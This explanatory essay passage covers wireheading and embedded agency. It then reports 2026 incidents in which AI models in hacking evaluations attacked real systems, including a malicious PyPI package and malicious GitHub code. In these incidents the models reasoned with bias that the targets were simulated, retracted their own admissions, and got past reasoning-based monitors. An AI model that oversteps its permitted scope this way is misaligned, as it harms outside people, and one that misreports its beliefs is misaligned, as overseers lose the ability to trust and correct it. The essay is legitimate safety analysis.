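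*P* > *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which means *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

With an average honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. At *P* = 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and ignoring it at most 0.65. An agent that earns 0.9 honestly might not use the box until it was about 91% sure that the box existed. The agent's calculation is correct, because its goal is to get a high number, whatever its designers wanted the number to measure.

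Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, mostly with informal arguments:

| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Fakes the reward and can let true information through |
| A goal that it recognises from its observations | Fakes observations in which it has reached the goal |
| Correct predictions | Fakes observations that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoids using the box consistently |

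The knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Observations it wrote itself would rule out very few, so it prefers real observations.

The goal seeker and the prediction seeker lose accurate information about the world when they use the box, but the reward seeker can keep it. In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Once the box reports full reward at every step, the reward seeker can lose reward only if its code is changed. Under some simplifying conditions, the best such agent acts exactly as if its only aim were to survive, and it needs true information to notice threats. So an agent that is deluded about its reward can be useless to its designers and still be highly capable.

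*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends another way to avoid the box: having the agent judge outcomes by its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that wants a clean floor, and whose model includes the box, gains nothing by showing itself a picture of a clean floor. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has more basic problems than the box, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

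### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant call the man with the video game Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and every detailed hypothesis she considers is at least partly wrong. She can also think about and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and her parts can work against each other.

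These four features lead to four research problems. How can an agent compare its options when its own choice is a fact about the world? How can it learn when none of its hypotheses is true? How can it trust a more capable successor with its goals? And how can it keep its own parts from pursuing other aims?

Comparing options is harder than it sounds. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

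Suppose the agent finds a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It then takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because "I take the $10" is now false, and in formal logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent will find the proof and take the $5 every time.

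People take the $10 without trouble, even though they are as much a part of their world as Emmy is of hers. The puzzle therefore shows a flaw in one way of formalising choice, but gives no reason to think that embedded agents must be less capable than AIXI would be.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can hardly avoid thinking about itself when others are trying to predict it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, containing both the agent and its environment. Such an agent predicts its own next actions along with its next observations.

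An agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about what others will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting earns 2 more points if the other copy cooperates and 1 more if it defects. But if an agent believes that its twin will match its choice with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* points from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%, even though the calculation gives no weight to the twin's interests.

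Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for agents that are part of their world. They also prove that an agent that favours short programs will expect others to resemble it to some extent, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

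An agent's predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute what another AIXI will do, so AIXI doesn't meet this condition when it shares a world with another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Agents with access to one can form consistent predictions of each other without an endless regress of each modeling the other's model of it.

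Wyeth and Hutter point out that an ordinary computer could approximate one such oracle ever more closely, which nobody has shown for AIXI. Even so, the agents would need unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter also examined a simpler repair that researchers had usually assumed would fail, in which AIXI predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. They proved that this agent may never learn an environment that repeats its last action back to it, but their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would go wrong if it chose its own. A version whose probabilities always add up to 1 eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment.

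## How AI agents mistake the real world for a simulation

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during security exercises, and some wrote in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, they received accurate observations, but they misunderstood their own situation, partly because their instructions misdescribed it. In each of the runs at Anthropic, the ag

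 actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human help, so these agents are the closest current examples of high capability without a correct grasp of what is real.

### Exercises with a live connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first cases. Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must find a secret piece of text, the flag, on another machine. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. This was false, because the machines were connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

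Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into an outside organisation's systems. Three models were responsible, and each reacted differently to signs that its targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real. In two of them, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop any run on the grounds that the company was real.

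Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, also mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, but stopped when it recognised that one belonged to a real company.

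In July, Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to a false belief. The models thought, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, because Anthropic had told them so. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and was cautiously encouraged that the newest model had stopped by itself. On this account, the models lacked a tie to reality, namely a true belief about their own situation.

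Mythos 5's mistake about the date fits this account. It treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them, but the date was correct. The actual present can look like an invented future to a model whose training text ends earlier.

### How far the signs should have moved them

A false instruction at the start doesn't settle what a model should believe twenty hours later. Suppose a model begins 99% confident that it is in a simulation, so the odds that the world is real are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule says to multiply these odds, for each new sign, by the number of times likelier that sign is if the world is real than if it is simulated. Realistic details are common in security exercises, so a single sign may be only twice as likely in the real world. Five independent signs of this strength give

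(1/99) × 2<sup>5</sup> = 32/99.

Odds of 32 to 99 are a probability of 32/131, or about 24%. Two more signs would raise it to 56%, and ten in all to 91%. A reader who explains away every sign in effect multiplies the odds by 1 each time, so the probability stays at 1% however many signs there are.

This works only if the signs are independent. If one convincing copy of a website would account for all five, they count as little more than one sign, and the probability rises only to about 2%. So a model could see many realistic pages and still have good reason to doubt that they are real.

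The model could not reasonably explain the signs by supposing, as the research model did, that somebody had copied the whole internet. A perfect replica would produce the same signs as reality, so no sign could favor one over the other. But the replica also needs a starting probability. Suppose the model assigns 1% to reality, 0.1% to a perfect replica and 98.9% to an ordinary simulation. After the same five signs, the probability of reality rises to about 24% and that of the replica to about 2%. Further signs would make an ordinary simulation less likely, but reality would always remain ten times as likely as the replica.

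A model should hold back from an attack even if it thinks the target is probably simulated. Most people would refuse to fire a gun at a stranger if there were a 1% chance that it was loaded. A model would have to be very confident that the target is simulated to justify an attack, and the easiest way to become more confident is to check.

### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, in which it withdrew the simple account that its models had honestly held a false belief. It added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also conceded that it had inferred too much about what its models believed from what they said they believed.

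Anthropic now saw two faults in the models. The first, which it calls biased reasoning, is reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 showed both and was the model that worried Anthropic most.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of reality at all, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that the original had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only three outputs (1%) to be real. It had described 72% as parts of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

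This comparison is a little unfair to the original, because the fresh copies saw each output without the preceding context and so may have started out much readier to call things real. Someone who has been warned of a fire drill is right to react differently to an alarm. But a warning can't explain why the model's answers changed so much during the run, when the internet was real throughout. Anthropic replayed the run up to many different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the package it was near zero. The figure later jumped back to about 40%, just after software had condensed the model's long history into a summary.

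In the most telling experiment, Anthropic returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload, edited the preceding output to make it clearer that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model always abandoned that route only when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the continuations.

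So Mythos 5 had grounding in reality but disregarded it. Information about its situation entered its reasoning and changed what it wrote, but had no clear effect on its actions until only one interpretation was possible.

Much the same happened with instructions. A reminder to leave all systems outside the task alone stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more inclined to continue and also affected how it read new evidence.

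#### Whether the model knew

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 was sincere. In one replay, Anthropic asked how likely the target was to be real, and the model answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead in that case, the model called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, though it had learned nothing new. In similar exchanges, it took back its admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its operators would not read the answer (27% compared with 13%).

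Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 19% of the actions in which the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, the translation contained some version of "this is real". But the translations can include false details, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The contradictory answers show that some of what the model said was not an honest report, but not which part.

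This uncertainty matters in practice because people also use a model's written reasoning to supervise it. When tested on the record of the incident, one of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. With the reasoning included, the monitor had also accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real.

#### What the error cost

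The Mythos 5 case gives little support to the hope that a deluded system would fail before it did harm. Mythos 5 did fail at its task, because its session ran out while it was preparing another package, and a stranger's computer was unlikely to hold a fictional company's flag anyway. But by then it had taken well over a thousand actions on the real internet and had got into a security company's database. The mistake that kept it from its goal hardly interfered with the skills it used along the way.

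An AI agent's computer skills depend mostly on facts that are the same in a good simulation and in the real world. A password that opens a simulated database would open an identical real one. But the agent needs to know whether the database is real to decide whether to proceed and to predict what will happen to other people. An agent can therefore understand computers very well, get constant feedback from them, and still be badly wrong about the consequences of its actions.

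### Three other kinds of mistake

The research model was much more careful than Mythos 5. When its assigned target went down, it tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrote about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning about it. The evidence was somewhat mixed, since one well-known online resource was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. But the model labelled only 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy labelled 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

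The replays also undercut the encouraging part of the July report, in which the model recognised a real company and stopped. Replayed from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome was largely luck, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may well stop eventually. The company's name did matter, since the figure fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time.

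Explicit permission to stop would have helped. In another experiment, the instructions said that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and in every replay it stopped within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The research model had access to the real world and used it, but it judged what it found by a standard that favoured continuing.

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real, answering yes 89% of the time when asked about this during replays. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system, because it assumed that the organisers had arranged this. When Anthropic added a business record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a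 direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

Permission depends on what other people have agreed to, so the model's mistake was about other agents rather than physical facts. The model rarely raised the question of whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who exactly had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had, so it already had the knowledge it needed but had not used it.

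The fourth incident comes closest to a case in which the AI was actually cut off from people. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also attacked machines belonging to someone else. Nobody received its attempts to stop, so nobody corrected it. The failed commands don't fully explain the attacks, though, because the model never considered in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack these machines, and it soon dropped the thought that they might be unrelated to the exercise.

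Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case with OpenAI's models. In another test by Irregular, the models accidentally had internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company.

### The maintainer on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own hacking exercises in July. It reviewed 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and tried to get the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's first technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.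 The report left open how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, using a simulated copy of the incident. They started from the summary that replaces a model's history once that history grows too long. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it direct questions.

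With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 correctly answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, and the model still kept attacking in 3 of 25 samples.

Most of the other models in the study also attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm someone, though Opus 5.5 never attacked. This mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

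#### Arguments that support only one answer

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of reasons that models gave for calling the maintainer simulated and that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the designers of the exercise. But many human programmers use such assistants and keep the same file. If the file is about as likely to appear with a human maintainer as with a simulated one, then by Bayes' rule it should not change the odds that the maintainer is simulated.

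Other arguments were circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that the designers of an exercise would never direct it at a real stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the designers had directed it at him, but the model had found the project by searching GitHub. It sometimes argued that because independent sources agreed about the date, the whole internet must be a high-quality imitation. But sources would be expected to agree in the real world, so their agreement is slight evidence against a simulation.

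All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the other conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was simply to complete the task.

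As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also tested whether this was a sensible response to new evidence. They gave a separate model the results Mythos 5 had seen and asked it to judge only whether those results were more likely if the maintainer was connected to the exercise or if he wasn't, ignoring how likely each conclusion was beforehand. In 18 of 25 runs it judged that the results were evidence against a connection, in 6 that they were neutral, and in 1 that they were evidence for one. This test separates the strength of the evidence from the starting belief, which Anthropic's test with fresh copies did not, but it still relies on a language model's judgment and on a simulated copy of the incident.

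Anthropic published its own analysis of the GitHub incident on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Two organisations with access to the same transcripts came to similar conclusions, though they worked closely together. METR had agreed to investigate independently, with an initial eight weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and records, and AISI was also sharing its transcripts. METR's findings were not yet available when AISI published its study.

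### How often it happens in newer models

A handful of incidents can't show how common a behaviour is, so both organisations built simulated exercises to measure it. Anthropic gave its models hacking tasks that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

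| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic | Malicious code sent to an outsider, Järviniemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both tests, but the results for the newer models differ widely. One reason may be that Anthropic counted more kinds of action. Its exercises also used a second AI model that tried to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns against reading the figures as rates for ordinary use. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra sent malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it usually gave practical obstacles as its reason, so it might have sent the code if the attack had been easier.

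A deeper difficulty is that the models in these tests really were in a simulation. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but described the people it met as bots or actors. Concluding that nobody will be hurt is reasonable when an exercise contains messages that plainly come from a language model, but the same conclusion would be a serious error in a real incident.

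This makes Astra's result especially hard to interpret. In 89% of AISI's runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise counting such behaviour as evidence of a fault, partly because models make the same statement when it is false. According to an OpenAI figure they cite, models mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from real work.

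### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. It overlaps with the belief that the surroundings are simulated, but it can have the opposite effect. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more freely, while one that thinks people are checking its behaviour may behave better than it otherwise would. Its good results are then weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

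In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether these models had become safer or just better at noticing tests.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. They gave the models simulated research work at an AI company, with opportunities for sabotage. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this in 12.7% of cases when it answered without first reasoning in writing, and in 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

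A model can detect tests more often than it mentions them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of ordinary conversations. But when the researchers showed complete records to a separate copy of the model and asked directly whether they were tests, the copy identified at least 98.9% of each kind of standard test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.38% of ordinary conversations as tests.

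Ordinary conversations vastly outnumber tests, so even that small second error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations are tests. At these rates, the copy would flag about 99 of the tests and about 5,400 ordinary conversations, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A model in everyday use that acted on every suspicion that nothing was at stake would nearly always be wrong.

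Closer imitations of real use give models fewer cues that they are in a simulation. Souly and colleagues ran ordinary programming tasks in an environment modelled closely on a real coding assistant, then asked models to tell these runs from records of real use. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to identify, perhaps because few real users ask for anything like them. Williams and colleagues took real conversations and had the model write only the next reply. All three of their measures of awareness then came within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic.

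As tests become more realistic, a model has less evidence for telling them apart from the real world, so it may also mistake real situations for tests. A sensible policy is to treat the people it meets as real unless it has strong evidence that they aren't, because treating real people as simulated can do far more harm than treating simulated people as real. Whether a model cares about that harm depends on its regard for others, not on how much evidence it has about its surroundings.

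### Where the habit may come from

During training, an AI agent that guesses its world is simulated is usually right. Developers train agents largely on imitation websites and made-up companies, because mistakes there hurt nobody. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the models have drawn a reasonable conclusion from unrepresentative experience, like someone who is slow to leave a burning building because every fire alarm they have heard before was a drill.

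Training may also have taught worse lessons. Some simulated tasks were faulty and had no permitted solution. In about 0.025% of the training episodes for Mythos 5, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was not real. In one example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it believed it was in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox, but the same habit would do harm outside one. This behaviour became less common during training, so Anthropic doubts that its training directly rewarded it, and has found no single cause.

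Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise more generally that rewarding completed tasks in training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, true or not. A false belief that removes an obstacle would then be an advantage unless training punished it. They call their evidence for this indirect, since they didn't have access to the details of how the models were trained. If they are right, feedback can make a model more skilled but less accurate about its own situation, because the feedback measures only skill.

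Changing what the model is rewarded for seems to reduce the problem. Anthropic had prepared some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. It later trained another version from the same halfway point with a larger set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1. The comparison used only twelve simulated scenarios, and another model did the scoring.

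## Whether thought and skill need other minds

The agents in those incidents worked alone for hours, but they had learned their skills from what people had written. Some philosophers think that a creature that had never dealt with another mind would have no thoughts at all, however cleverly it behaved. Others think only that a creature on its own would never become very capable. Scores in games and tests are evidence about the second claim, but they can't settle the first, because it is about what makes an inner state a thought.

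### Two creatures and a common cause

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in essays from the 1980s and 1990s that thought needs other minds. He called his argument triangulation, after the way surveyors locate a distant point by sighting it from two places.

Suppose a child says "table" whenever she sees a table. The table causes her to say it, but so do the light coming off the table and the pattern on her retinas. Her behaviour alone doesn't show which of these causes her word is about. Suppose also that an observer who responds to tables notices that she makes the same sound whenever something he too would class as a table is in front of her. One chain of causes leads to the child and another to him, and the chains meet at the table rather than at anyone's retinas. Davidson concluded that her word is about this shared cause.

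Davidson also argued that if a solitary creature treats a cardboard cut-out as a table, we could just as well say that it was responding to table-shaped things all along and made no mistake. Once two creatures expect the same responses from each other, one can respond to the cut-out while the other doesn't, and this introduces a distinction between how things seem and how they are. Davidson held that a creature can't believe anything without the idea of this distinction, because believing something means taking it as true, which requires understanding that it might be false. He thought that creatures could get this idea only by communicating in language.

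A second creature doesn't remove all the ambiguity, because the child and the observer both respond to the table but also to its surface. A single creature can also have more than one causal route to an object. When someone walks around a table and then leans on it, the causal chains behind what they see and feel meet at the table. Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception does something like this automatically, because visual systems work out an object's constant size and shape from changing images, even in animals with little social life.

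The world can expose errors too. A person who tries to put a cup on the cardboard table will see it fall. Davidson could reply that this surprises her without giving her the idea of having been wrong. The dispute is about whether revising an expectation already involves that idea. Capability doesn't depend on the answer, because a robot that stops putting cups on cardboard has improved either way.

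### Swampman

Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and destroying him as he stood nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and goes on writing philosophy. Davidson said it doesn't recognise the friends, since it has never met them, and its words mean nothing, because it never learned them in situations that would have given them meaning.

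Swampman lacks a history. Coelho Mollo and Millière give history a similar role when they credit some language models with reference. A copy of a language model on a new server isn't a Swampman, because its numbers come from the original's training. A better parallel would be a computer in which random electrical faults happened to produce the same numbers. On Davidson's view, that computer's output would mean nothing, even though it would write the same working software as the trained model.

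Many philosophers cannot believe Davidson's claim that Swampman has no thoughts. But even if Davidson was right, the being in his story has all the abilities of an accomplished philosopher without ever having dealt with anyone. The story doesn't explain how such a being could arise except by a miracle.

### Following a rule alone

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to count in twos. He does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Every example his teacher gave him also fits the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so the examples alone don't explain what makes his continuation wrong.

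Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 might work out 68 + 57 and get 125. Her earlier answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke could find no fact about her, in her past answers or in her mind, that showed she had meant addition all along. His solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein with some reservations, was that we say a person follows a rule when her answers agree with her community's. For a person considered in isolation, there would be no difference between following a rule and thinking she was. Wittgenstein wrote that, for a man who keeps a private diary of a sensation, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right".

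A. J. Ayer had already objected in 1954 with the example of a Robinson Crusoe who grows up alone on his island from infancy. Ayer thought this Crusoe could invent names for the birds around him and sometimes misapply them. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker later argued that Wittgenstein never meant to exclude such a person. They read Wittgenstein as ruling out only a language that nobody else could possibly learn, and a visitor could learn Crusoe's bird names by watching him.

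Kripke's solution also has a difficulty, which Simon Blackburn pointed out. A community has worked out only finitely many sums, so its past answers fit countless strange rules as well. If correctness is just agreement, a whole community can't be wrong about a sum.

In practice, Crusoe benefits from checking his sums against the world. If he stores 68 dried fish and then 57 more, and expects to find 5, he will be surprised to find 125. A sceptic can still say that this shows only that quaddition is a bad way to count fish, not that Crusoe meant something else by his sign. That may be true, but Crusoe still has a method that works. A proof checker such as Lean can correct a machine in the same way, although people had to write the checker.

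Language models aren't isolated from other language users. Reto Gubelmann argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024) that the symbol grounding problem arises only on the view that words get their meaning by standing for things in the world or items in a private language of thought. If meaning lies in public use that follows shared norms, a model doesn't need to link its words to such things. People already hold language models to these norms. When a chatbot calls a married man a bachelor, users say it is wrong, just as they would of a person.

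This answers the worry about solitude, since a model learns from public language and people correct how it uses that language. It is less clear that the model follows the norms in Wittgenstein's sense. We also call a thermometer wrong when it reads 30 degrees in the snow, but we don't think it has broken a rule it accepted. A model that can explain and withdraw a mistake comes closer to following a rule, though Mythos 5 withdrew many of its admissions without having learned anything new.

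### Why self-play works in chess

Researchers can test the claim about skill directly by training agents without people and then pairing them with people. AlphaZero mastered chess by training without people. It succeeded partly because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses.

Self-play in such a game searches for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against every possible opponent. If some reply could push the result lower, the opponent would gain by switching to it, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. So it doesn't matter that the agent has never met a human, because a human who plays strangely can't push the agent's result below that minimum and may raise it.

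*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares competitive games with games in which both players receive the same reward. In its competitive example, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3 points, and a human mistake gives it 7. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 8, and a human mistake leaves both players with 1.

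Two agents can fail to cooperate even when neither makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they choose the same one. An agent that practises with itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. Two agents that have practised separately will usually have settled on different levers. If each picks among the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Two players who take their lack of prior contact into account should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Agents that practise only with themselves never learn to choose it, because it is the worst lever with a familiar partner.

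### Agents that met strangers

Hanabi is a card game in which partners see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and together try to complete five coloured stacks, for a maximum of 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained several copies of a leading self-play agent separately and then paired them. They also tested other-play, a method that shuffles the colour names differently for each partner during training, so that a secret code based on a particular colour stops working. Some versions also learned to predict whether a card in their own hand was playable.

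| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first agent was nearly perfect with its usual partner and almost useless with an unfamiliar one. One copy used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another copy read the same hint as "play your second card". Twenty people from a board-game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

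Carroll and colleagues had found the same weakness in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. Self-play agents that relied on everyone circling the kitchen clockwise kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, one agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while its human partner filled the other pot.

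Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with a crude imitation of human play, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. In a study with 60 people, this agent earned more than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after Carroll and colleagues removed games in which people weren't trying to cooperate, but fell just short of significance with those games included (p = 0.06). People also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which made these agents look better than in simulation.

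Diplomacy shows the contrast within a single game. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and an attack often succeeds only if one player's order to support it exactly matches another's order to move. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, by self-play in a version where players can't talk. In a two-player, zero-sum variant, DORA's average score against top human players was 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

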